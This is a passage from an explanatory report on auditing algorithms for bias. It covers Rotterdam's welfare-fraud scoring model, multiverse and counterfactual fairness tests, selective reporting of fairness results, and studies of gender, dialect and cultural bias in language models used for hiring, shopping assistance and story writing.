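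The outcome the model is trained to predict needs the same scrutiny. Rotterdam trained its model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", but the "fraud" label included honest mistakes. Someone who misunderstood a form in Dutch could therefore get the same label as someone who hid income. Poor Dutch might then predict the "fraud" label even if people with poor Dutch were no more likely to be dishonest.

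The way Rotterdam chose people for investigation may also have distorted the labels. It picked some at random, followed up anonymous tips about others, and ran "theme investigations" of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose women and men break the rules equally often, but tips lead to a confirmed breach in 50% of cases and theme investigations in 25%. If 80% of the women investigated and 20% of the men were chosen because of tips, and the rest through theme investigations, the records will show breaches for 45% of the women and 30% of the men. A model fitted to these records will score women as riskier. An auditor can spot this danger by asking where the labels came from, but needs the results of random checks to measure it.

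### Weights and importance

Readers of the AMAS documentation can see from the negative weight that being a woman lowered the score. Rotterdam's model has no such weights. It is a gradient boosting machine, in this case a sequence of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people by up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns a number based on the answers. Each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Because a question about gender can follow different questions in different trees, being a woman may raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all.

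Developers of such models usually rank the variables by importance, a measure of how much each one contributes to the predictions. In Rotterdam's ranking, age was nearly three times as important as the next variable. But importance doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers a person's score, and age would have ranked just as high if the model had penalised the old. Lighthouse Reports had to change people's ages and score them again to find that the young fared worse. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. The training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample, so the model had very little evidence for how it scored the youngest.

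Correlated variables can also make each other's effect look smaller. Suppose a city records twice that someone has learned Dutch, as a passed test and as a completed course, and the same people have both. If half the model's trees use the test and the other half use the course, each variable gets about half the importance a single one would have had. An auditor who changes only the test result will also see only half the effect. Rotterdam recorded success in the language requirement in several variables, so an auditor of its model has to treat them as a group.

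### Counterfactual tests on Rotterdam's model

Lighthouse Reports tested two definitions of equal treatment. It counted a score as high risk if it fell in the top 10% of the training data, the same cut-off as in Rotterdam's code. *Simple statistical parity* requires equal selection rates:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

*Controlled statistical parity* requires equal rates for women and men who are alike in every other respect:

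P(high risk | woman, c) = P(high risk | man, c)

where c stands for all their other characteristics. For simple parity, the journalists compared the scores of the women and men in the training data. For controlled parity, they made two copies of the data, turned everyone in one copy into a man and everyone in the other into a woman, and scored both. This is a counterfactual test on thousands of people at once.

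| Comparison between copies of the data | Ratio of high-risk shares |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.22 |
| Language requirement not passed and passed 720 days ago | more than 1.5 |
| Women and men | 1.25 |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | more than 5 |

In the first two rows, changing the language requirement alone had a much smaller effect than changing all the measures of Dutch proficiency, which is why testers have to change related variables together. The model's penalty for poor Dutch is the main evidence of cultural bias, because language was the closest proxy for ethnic origin that the journalists could find. The proxy is imperfect because some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

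#### Why the gender effect grew

In the original training data, women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's. When the journalists changed only gender, the difference grew to almost 0.02. The two figures fit together if the raw gap is a sum:

raw gap = effect of gender + effect of other differences between women and men

0.01 ≈ 0.02 + (−0.01)

The other differences must have lowered women's scores relative to men's. The journalists suggest as one possibility that women on welfare had better Dutch. They also ran the tests on an artificial dataset that imitated the training data. In that dataset, being a woman still raised a person's score, but the other differences outweighed this effect, and the model rated men as high risk slightly more often. An auditor who compared only selection rates in that dataset would have concluded that the model slightly disadvantaged men.

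Parenthood showed the opposite pattern. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the data was changed to make everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the overrepresentation came from variables correlated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

Parity in a counterfactual test cannot replace parity in selection rates, or vice versa, because the test shows how a model uses a variable, while selection rates show the outcome for each group.

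#### What the combined profiles measure

The migrant mother is the most striking result, but the comparison changes gender, children, relationship history, finances, housing and language all at once, so the factor of five is not the effect of being a woman or a migrant alone. The journalists also built the profiles partly from traits they already knew raised the score, so the ratio compares two people near opposite ends of the model's range. The typical gap between migrant women and Dutch men was probably smaller.

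The profiles show how moderate penalties add up. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 among people with children and 0.022 among people without, so mothers received no extra penalty beyond those for women and for parents. But when the journalists gave everyone in the data the migrant mother's traits, more than 26% scored above the high-risk threshold.

Changing people's traits can also create people who are very unlikely to exist, such as someone over 60 with a very young child. The journalists found more than 130 rules that link variables (for example, a parent must have at least one child) and changed linked variables together. These rules prevent contradictions but still allow combinations that almost never occur. The model scores people with these combinations too, based on few or no similar cases. Testing gender required changing only one variable, so that result is more trustworthy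 than the result for the migrant mother.

The training data were also unrepresentative. About half of the people in them were labelled "fraud", compared with 21% in a random sample of Rotterdam's recipients. Scores in the training data were therefore too high on average, and so was the threshold the journalists derived from them. With an estimate of the real threshold, nearly 50% of the "migrant mothers" would have been high risk. Rotterdam also retrained the model every year, so the results apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

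### Error rates and Rotterdam's reply

A counterfactual test can't show whether a difference in scores is an error. If women had broken the rules more often than men with the same records, a higher score for them would have been accurate. To find out, an auditor has to compare false positive rates or false discovery rates, which requires labels showing who broke the rules. The accidental release didn't include these labels, and Rotterdam refused to provide them.

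The journalists obtained the city's evaluation of the whole model, which found it 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If this refers to the share of selected people who had broken the rules, the model would have raised that share from 21% to about 32%, and roughly two in three of those selected would have done nothing wrong. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the model was still a weak basis for searching someone's home. The figure can't show whether the innocent people selected were more often women or migrants.

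Rotterdam could have found out whether its model was biased. It had the labels, and it had chosen some people at random, which avoids the distortion from tips and theme investigations. Its code contained a script that checked whether the top 10% of scores included too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city's handbook for data scientists didn't mention the script, and Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used it. The script compared selection rates rather than errors and didn't cover language, so it would have missed the largest cultural effect unless that effect showed up by district.

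In its reply, Rotterdam accepted the findings and said that its own later tests had produced similar results. It had changed the selection of variables four times but couldn't remove the bias, so it suspended the model in 2021. The city now regards the language variables as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It also said that no such model could be entirely free of bias, and that the model's purpose was to notice changes in people's circumstances before they had to repay large sums. It planned a more transparent replacement but declined to share details.

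### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

All the tests so far examine one finished model. They can show that it treats groups differently, but not whether its developers could have avoided this. A developer may argue that reducing the difference would make the model less accurate.

Developers can often reduce a scoring model's gender bias without making it less accurate. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and that 50 of each would do it well. Model A selects 50 men and 30 women, of whom 65 would do well. Model B selects 40 men and 40 women, of whom 65 would also do well. Both models classify 150 of the 200 applicants correctly, but A selects men far more often than women. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) concludes from such cases that accuracy and fairness need not conflict, because practitioners can often develop many equally accurate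 models and choose one with less disparity.

A developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest of these models. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that a model drawn at random from the equally accurate ones was much less fair than the fairest among them. Their result probably overstates how much fairness a company can gain, because they count every possible way of assigning yes or no to the people in a dataset as a model, including many that no ordinary training procedure would produce.

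A company cannot search forever for a fairer model, even though another attempt might always find one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure that a company can use to show it has searched enough.

If model A rejects a woman and the equally accurate model B invites her, her rejection depends on which model the firm happened to choose. Dai and colleagues show that the chance of such a reversal depends partly on how certain the prediction about a person is. If predictions about women are less certain than those about men, arbitrary decisions will affect more women, even if both groups have the same selection rate.

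### Refitting the model under many design choices

An auditor can look for such alternatives systematically with a *multiverse analysis*. The auditor lists the decisions that went into a model and the reasonable options for each, fits a model for every combination, and measures each model's fairness and accuracy. The method comes from psychology, where researchers use it to see how much a finding depends on choices in data processing.

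*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted multiverse analysis, which compares results across different combinations of design decisions, to test fairness. The models predicted whether Americans with low incomes had public health insurance. The researchers varied nine decisions, including whether to use race and sex as variables, whether to group ages into bands, which type of model to fit and where to set the threshold. This gave 61,440 combinations.

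For each model they calculated the *equalized odds difference* between racial groups. This is the larger of two gaps, the biggest difference between any two groups in false positive rate and the biggest difference in true positive rate (of the people who should be selected, the share the model selects). A value of 0 means equal error rates, and 1 is the worst possible result.

The 61,440 values covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% and correlated only weakly with the fairness measure (0.19). The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in fairness each decision explained.

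| Decision | Share of the variation in fairness |
|---|---|
| How to divide the records into training and test data | 37.5% |
| The division and the threshold in combination | 31.3% |
| Threshold | 8.1% |
| Any other decision or combination | less than 1% each |

The decision that developers argue about most, whether to leave out race or sex, hardly mattered here.

Part of the huge range in the top row is probably noise from tiny groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the records. If only two of its members are in the test data, its error rates can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a measure that takes the largest gap between any two groups will often depend on them. Moving one person from the training data to the test data could then change the result drastically without changing the model much. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and found similar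 variation and a similar ranking of decisions. This shows that the division of the records matters every time, but not that the same way of dividing them is always the fairest.

#### Separating design bias from bias in the records

Every model in the analysis learns from the same records, so differences in fairness between them can't come from society's prejudices alone. Suppose a fraud model's false positive rate is 12 percentage points higher for women than for men. An auditor refits it in 200 ways, and among the models that are at least as accurate, the gap ranges from 5 to 14 points. Different design choices would have reduced the gap to 5 points without losing accuracy, so at least 7 of the 12 points are design bias. But the best of 200 results is partly luck, so the auditor should measure that model's gap again on new records before relying on the 7-point figure.

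The remaining 5 points may come from social bias in the records or from a decision that the auditor didn't vary. Simson and colleagues varied nine decisions, but none concerned the target, which caused the racial gap in the American hospital model. An analysis like theirs would have left that gap in place and made it look like a property of the data.

Analyzing every model takes a lot of computation, but a sample can be enough. When the researchers used a random 1% of the models (about 614), their estimates of each decision's importance correlated at 0.996 with the full results. The sample was less reliable for ranking the minor decisions.

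In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) applied the method to German records of unemployed people and found a problem involving gender and nationality together. They fitted 900 models to predict who would stay unemployed for more than a year. Each model gave one answer when it was confident and both answers when it wasn't, and was meant to include the true outcome for 90% of people.

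In the median model, this share was 92.7% for men without German nationality and 88.6% for women without it, a gap that the combined figure of 91.1% does not show. The model would give a confident wrong answer to 114 out of 1,000 non-German women, compared with 73 out of 1,000 non-German men. Models built from many decision trees gave confident answers more often but made more mistakes about non-German women, so a developer who chose the most confident model would tend to increase those mistakes.

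#### Which choices are defensible

The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which options the auditor includes. Simson and colleagues advise against dropping small racial groups from the training data, but they included it as an option because published studies do it. One version discarded 27% of the records. Including such options shows what careless practice can do, but it widens the range of results beyond what a careful developer would produce.

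In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams in psychology that each ran a multiverse analysis on the same datasets about teenagers' use of digital technology. The teams reached opposing conclusions because they disagreed about which analyses were reasonable. Rohrer and colleagues value the method mainly as a tool for criticism, and they warn against reading its results as probabilities. If 90% of the models in an analysis are fair, that doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that fairness is achievable in practice, because the auditor chose the options and many of the models are nearly identical. Criticism is often enough for an audit, since finding one equally accurate and clearly fairer model is enough to refute the claim that a gap was unavoidable.

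One way to decide what is reasonable is to ask people outside the development team. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers on a citizen science website to make such decisions, then removed the options that a wide majority rejected. The volunteers sometimes made better choices than practitioners commonly do.

### Selective reporting of fairness results

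The auditor's choices can change the result even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model's false positive rate is 10% for native speakers and 5%, 10% and 15% for three equally large groups of immigrants. If the auditor combines the immigrants, their rate is also 10% and the gap disappears. If the auditor compares all four groups, the largest gap is 10 percentage points. A company that wants to look fair can calculate both results and publish only the one for the combined group.

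Simson and colleagues measured how much a model's fairness value depends on how it is evaluated. They evaluated every model in 28 ways, by combining or separating the racial groups, keeping or excluding small ones, and using all the test data or one of six subsets, such as only US citizens. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfectly fair, the highest and lowest values differed by at least 0.9 for 94.5% of the models. One model with a typical amount of variation had a value of 0.64 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another. Tiny groups probably exaggerate these figures too, but a company could exploit that noise as easily as a real difference.

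*Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. If an unfair model has a 5% chance of passing any one evaluation, it has a 76% chance of passing at least one of 28 independent ones (1 − 0.95²⁸). Real evaluations of the same model overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. A company can also switch to a different measure of fairness, for example from error rates to selection rates.

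Publishing the results of all 28 evaluations exposes this kind of selection, because readers can see whether the advertised value is typical or the best of the 28. It also takes much less work than refitting, since the auditor needs only one model. A company could still omit unfavourable evaluations, so publishing works better if the auditor commits to the groups, data and measures before seeing any scores.

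Whether a model passes a bias test can depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a language model with 24 billion parameters classify people as employed or not, and set 5 percentage points as the largest acceptable gap in selection rates between women and men. With precise arithmetic, the gap was 5.7 points and the model failed. In a compressed 8-bit format, which companies use to save memory, the gap was 4.2 points and the model passed. But the compressed version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and it failed when the researchers made it select as many people as the precise version. Smaller changes in arithmetic that left the stored parameters alone changed no verdict in the tests the researchers had planned in advance. Whenever a format did reverse a verdict at the original threshold, the gap had been so close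 to the limit that sampling error alone could have changed the result. Auditors should therefore report the margin of error around a gap as well as whether the model passed.

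## Testing a language model for gender and cultural bias

A language model can write about anything, so an auditor has to invent situations to test it in. The auditor writes prompts, runs them often enough to average out chance, and decides which differences between the answers matter. These decisions can change the result. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies that tested the same version of ChatGPT as a résumé screener. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found none.

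### Word associations

Older language technology represented each word as a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, and gave similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Caliskan and co-authors (2017) used these vectors to build the Word Embedding Association Test. For a name w, it calculates

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over career words a − average of cos(w, b) over family words b

and then

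S = total of s(w) over men's names − total of s(w) over women's names

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose "Paul" has an average similarity of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, while "Lisa" has 0.22 and 0.32. Then s is 0.10 for Paul and −0.10 for Lisa. If these are the only names in their groups, S is 0.20. *Bias in AI systems* notes that the test revealed persistent gender and racial associations.

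The test is of little use on current models, which compute a different vector for a word in each sentence. Companies rarely let outsiders see these vectors, and an auditor can't tell from an association between men's names and careers whom the model would hire. Most auditors now test the models' answers instead.

### Matched job applicants

The counterfactual test also works on a language model. The auditor submits the same text twice, changing only a name, a pronoun or a stated gender. For example, Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 suggested diagnoses for a patient short of breath from a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety disorder higher when the patient was a woman.

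Most of the large studies are about hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of experiments in which economists send matched applications to employers. They wrote fictitious profiles for about 6,000 American entry-level job postings and made two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. They asked the models whether to offer the applicant a phone interview and told them to answer only yes or no. Thirteen models each judged 48,048 pairs.

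Only the pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to only the man in 1,750 pairs and to only the woman in 827, so the gap was

(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 1.9 percentage points in favour of men

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

χ² = (|1,750 − 827| − 1)² / (1,750 + 827) = 330

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured men. Of the twelve newer models, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini) had no significant gap. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

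Several other studies found that chat models favour women. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) recombined the contents of 25,000 real résumés into about 361,000 fictitious ones and gave them random names. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the researchers report that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, a disadvantage that a test of gender alone would not have shown. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women.

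Other studies found instead that models favoured men. University of Washington researchers found that three models ranking résumés favoured women's names only 11% of the time. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) gave six small open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or an equally qualified "Ms. X". Most of the models chose the man more often. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate a salary from 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version. All five gave the men estimates that were 1.0% to 2.8% higher.

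#### Why the hiring studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. On the same Indian advertisements, Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time, Llama 3.1 41% and Gemma 2 87%. The University of Washington study also used models of a different kind, which Keita and colleagues classify as embedding models. These turn texts into vectors and rank résumés by similarity instead of writing answers. They may not go through anything like the post-training that teaches a chat model to answer carefully about women.

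The format of the question also affects how much bias a test finds. If a model gives "Mr." a probability of 55% for every job and always outputs the likelier answer, it will output "Mr." every time. If asked about the man and the woman separately, the same model might answer yes to both and show no gap. A forced choice can therefore turn a slight preference into a very large difference in the results, so Ministral's 1.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 1.9 points aren't directly comparable.

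In *FAIRE* (2025), the models ranked men's and women's versions of résumés against each other, with 1 as the best rank.

| Model | Average rank, men | Average rank, women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.37 | 1.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.11 | 1.89 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked men higher here but slightly favoured women when it scored résumés one at a time. GPT-4o mini ranked women higher but was among the models that gave men higher salary estimates in the study by Keita and colleagues. One possible reason is that answering a salary question can mean predicting what employers pay, which is more for men on average, while answering a hiring question can mean judging what an employer should do.

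The two versions of each résumé in the salary study also described the applicant differently. The men's used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the women's used "empathetic" and "people manager". Keita and colleagues tested the effects of gender and wording separately, using 300 résumés and four models. With identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert. The masculine descriptions raised it in every case. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. A test that changed only names would have missed the rest, even though real applicants may well describe themselves in such terms.

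The instructions given to a model can affect its bias as much as the choice of model does. Llama 3.1 chose the woman 11% of the time when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told it to adopt a disagreeable personality, and more than 95% of the time when they told it to adopt one very open to experience. An auditor who tests only one set of instructions can't tell how the model will behave under an employer's instructions.

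#### What a single gap can hide

A balanced overall result can hide unequal treatment. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it recommended women for exactly half of the jobs. Most of the models then recommended women for lower-paid jobs than men. The women's jobs paid about 9% less with Llama 3.1 (9 log points) and about 57% less with Ministral (84 log points, converted as 1 − e^(−0.84)). Llama 3 recommended women for higher-paid jobs than men.

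*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a control résumé with no name, because a gap between two candidates' scores doesn't show whether the model lowered one or raised the other. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a man's or a woman's name than with no name, and one Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either name than with no name. Comparing only men with women would have missed both effects.

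### Dialect

A job applicant who never mentions race or origin may still reveal it through dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave twelve models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tweets in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the writers. For a word x, such as an adjective or an occupation, the score is

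average over the pairs of ln( P(x after the African American English text) / P(x after the Standard American English text) )

A negative score means the model associates the word more with the standard text. Across 84 occupations the average was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4.5% less probable after the African American English text. The average difference was small, but the occupations least associated with African American English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, require a degree, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. In a hypothetical murder case, the models also chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

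When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive stereotypes among their strongest associations, but the stereotypes they most strongly associated with African American English were all negative. A test that only named the group would have given both models a good result.

Newer models show the same bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the difference grew when they saw both versions together, as a recruiter comparing applicants would. The researchers measured it with

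d = average difference between the paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences

This measure can rise because the differences become larger or more consistent, so a higher d doesn't by itself prove that the model judges the dialect more harshly.

Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias even worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found the same for speakers of seven German dialects. This seems to contradict the positive stereotypes in the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, but that study named a racial group, while the later ones named a way of speaking. Post-training may have taught models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

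The tweet pairs are a weakness of both American studies. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, point out that the crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions also made them more formal. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation. A model might rate a rude tweet badly in any dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had partly answered this objection by also testing individual grammatical features, such as "ain't" or a missing "is", each of which evoked the stereotypes. They also found that a general dislike of dialects or non-standard spelling couldn't explain the results. The existence of the bias is therefore well supported, but its size in the tweet experiments is less certain.

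Models may also fail to adapt to a dialect even when they don't insult its speakers. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested were more likely to continue African American English text in Standard American English than in the original dialect. When given versions of the same text in both dialects, they labeled its sentiment, such as positive or negative, differently in 15% to 53% of pairs.

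#### Whether a chatbot works equally well

Harvey and colleagues argue that an audit of a chatbot should measure whether people get what they came for. Their framework has five steps:

1. Choose a chatbot and a way to send it prompts.
2. Collect realistic questions, ideally from users.
3. Rewrite the questions in several dialects, and add typing errors if users are likely to make them.
4. Send every version and record the answers.
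5. Compare the quality of the answers between dialects, using a definition of quality that fits the chatbot's purpose.

The researchers tried this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They took questions Amazon had published and rewrote them in five varieties of English, using a program based on linguists' descriptions of dialects. They also included the original questions, versions without capitals or punctuation, and versions with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in Standard American English.

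Rufus failed far more often when a question about a product omitted the word "is". It answered 6 of 108 prompts wrongly (6%) when the word was included, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the word was omitted ("This jacket machine washable?"), it failed on 25 of 36 (69%), usually by searching for other products. The numbers are consistent with only six different questions in 24 versions each, so they show a clear fault but not how often real customers encounter it. Using rules to convert prompts into a dialect is also imperfect, and many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals. Even so, this test is more useful to a developer than an average rating for "intelligence" because it identifies a specific fault to repair.

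### National values and the language of the question

Comparing a model's answers with a national survey can reveal a cultural assumption that neither names nor dialects bring out. The auditor gives the model questions that pollsters have already put to representative samples in many countries, such as how important God is in the respondent's life, and repeats each question to get a stable average. If mₖ is the model's average answer to question k and cₖ is a country's, with all questions converted to the same scale, the distance between them is

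√( (m₁ − c₁)² + (m₂ − c₂)² + … )

Suppose a model answers two questions with 7 and 3. Its distance is 1 from a country whose average answers are 6 and 3, and 5 from a country whose average answers are 3 and 6.

*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao et al., 2024) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, by comparing their answers with survey results from different countries. All five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer as a person from a particular country. This brought the three newest models' answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. These models are now old, and the exact percentages may not hold for their successors.

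A model can also match a country's average answer without reflecting its people's views. If half of the people answer 2 and the other half 10, a model that always answers 6 has a distance of zero from the average, although nobody there gave that answer. Comparing the whole distribution of answers avoids this mistake.

To test the influence of language, the auditor translates a question, has someone else translate it back to check the meaning, and compares the model's answers in the two languages. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), Lu, Song and Zhang gave psychological questionnaires in English and Chinese to GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models' answers placed more weight on a person's ties to others and on context in Chinese than in English.

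Such a difference isn't necessarily a fault, since a person asking in Chinese may prefer advice that fits Chinese customs. But language doesn't reliably indicate country. Someone in India who writes in English may get answers based on American assumptions, and Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain may get answers based on the same assumptions as each other. An auditor can separate the effects of language and country by asking the question in each language with and without a stated country. If adding "I live in India" changes the English answer a lot, the model can produce an Indian answer but defaults to another country. If it changes nothing, the model may not have learned enough about India, which often depends on how much Indian text its developers included in the training data.

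### Free writing

A multiple-choice test can't show what a model adds when nobody asks about gender. *'Virtually Absent': AI Models Practically Erase Female Characters From Kids' Stories* (Nield, August 2026) reported that female characters appeared in 2% of 23,800 AI-written stories. In the original study, *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), the "stories" were completions of up to three sentences, and the prompt didn't mention children. In the prompt, an animal announced a trip to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and the model had to continue from the animal's arrival. The researchers counted the pronouns for seven kinds of animal and compared the results with 1,327 completions written by readers of an online magazine, all set at a river.

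| Author | Masculine | Feminine | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% |
| All models, river stories only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| People, river stories only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

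Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to create a feminine character. That figure compares people's river stories with the models' stories in all four settings. In river stories alone, the models were just under five times less likely to do so (13.4 / 2.8), and they also wrote fewer masculine characters than people did. Neutral wording reduced the masculine share by about a fifth and the feminine share by about four fifths. This supports the researchers' main argument that avoiding gender can remove female characters in particular.

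The models differ too much for neutrality to be the whole explanation. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, yet its stories had one feminine character for every 3.6 masculine ones, close to the one for every 3 in people's stories. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least and had one for every 36. Mistral's model was the second most neutral but had only nine feminine characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. The people in the comparison were readers who chose to take a magazine's survey, and they may not write like the general public.

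The study shows how to test a model's free writing by leaving the attribute open, generating many texts, counting the results, and comparing the count with a stated standard. The tester has to choose that standard, and the same model would get a different verdict if it were compared with equal numbers, with the two-to-one ratio of male to female animals that Nield cites for popular children's books, or with the habits of magazine readers.

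### Objections to the tests

A gap between a model's answers for two groups doesn't by itself harm anyone. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many didn't explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom or why. They distinguish *allocational harm*, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, from *representational harm*, in which it demeans a group or ignores its existence. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The others measured things such as word associations, on the assumption that these would eventually affect a hiring system.

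The hiring studies come closer because they measure a recommendation about an applicant, and the Rufus audit records whether a customer gets an answer. Blodgett and colleagues also hold that representational harm matters in its own right, so bias in the animal stories matters even without a link to anyone's salary. But they ask researchers to state such reasoning, and many still don't. Ghosh and Wilson, in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of research and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias.

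Short, artificial prompts may also fail to predict what a model does in ordinary use. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested this with six open models. They compared plain text, such as a sentence about a person with a moustache, with prompts that mentioned gender or gave an instruction, as bias tests usually do. For each pair of prompts they calculated

½ × ( |change in P(he)| + |change in P(she)| + |change in P(they)| )

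If the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" change from 60%, 20% and 20% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. Most of the models had an average shift of about 0.5, which is very large. Prompts that looked more like tests made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When the researchers made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the measured bias changed and sometimes reversed.

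A model may simply have learned that texts which discuss gender use "they" more often, and Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models detected the test. Either way, a good result on an obvious bias test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Gao and Kreiss recommend varying the prompts, reporting the range of results and hiding the purpose of the test among other questions. Realistic context can also reveal gaps that a bare prompt doesn't. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that adding such context to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates.

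Tests for bias can also contain their designers' assumptions. Most of the hiring studies offer only men and women, which leaves out non-binary applicants. Names signal class as well as gender and origin. Keita and colleagues checked whether four models could recognize the applicants' backgrounds from the résumés. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A small gap for Native American applicants in such a test might mean only that the models hadn't recognized the cue. Two good remedies are to check the cues first, as these researchers did, and to have members of the groups concerned write the prompts.

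Assumptions also determine which tests exist. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers, of which 151 (80%) examined gender and 25 (13%) nationality, and found little on non-Western communities. Their review probably understates the work on culture, because it covered only four publishers or conferences, and a paper on "cultural values" might contain none of its search terms ("bias", "harm" and "stereotype"). Even so, the imbalance is so large that a lack of evidence of bias against Khmer speakers, for example, mostly shows that few researchers have looked for it.

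### Tracing a bias to a design choice

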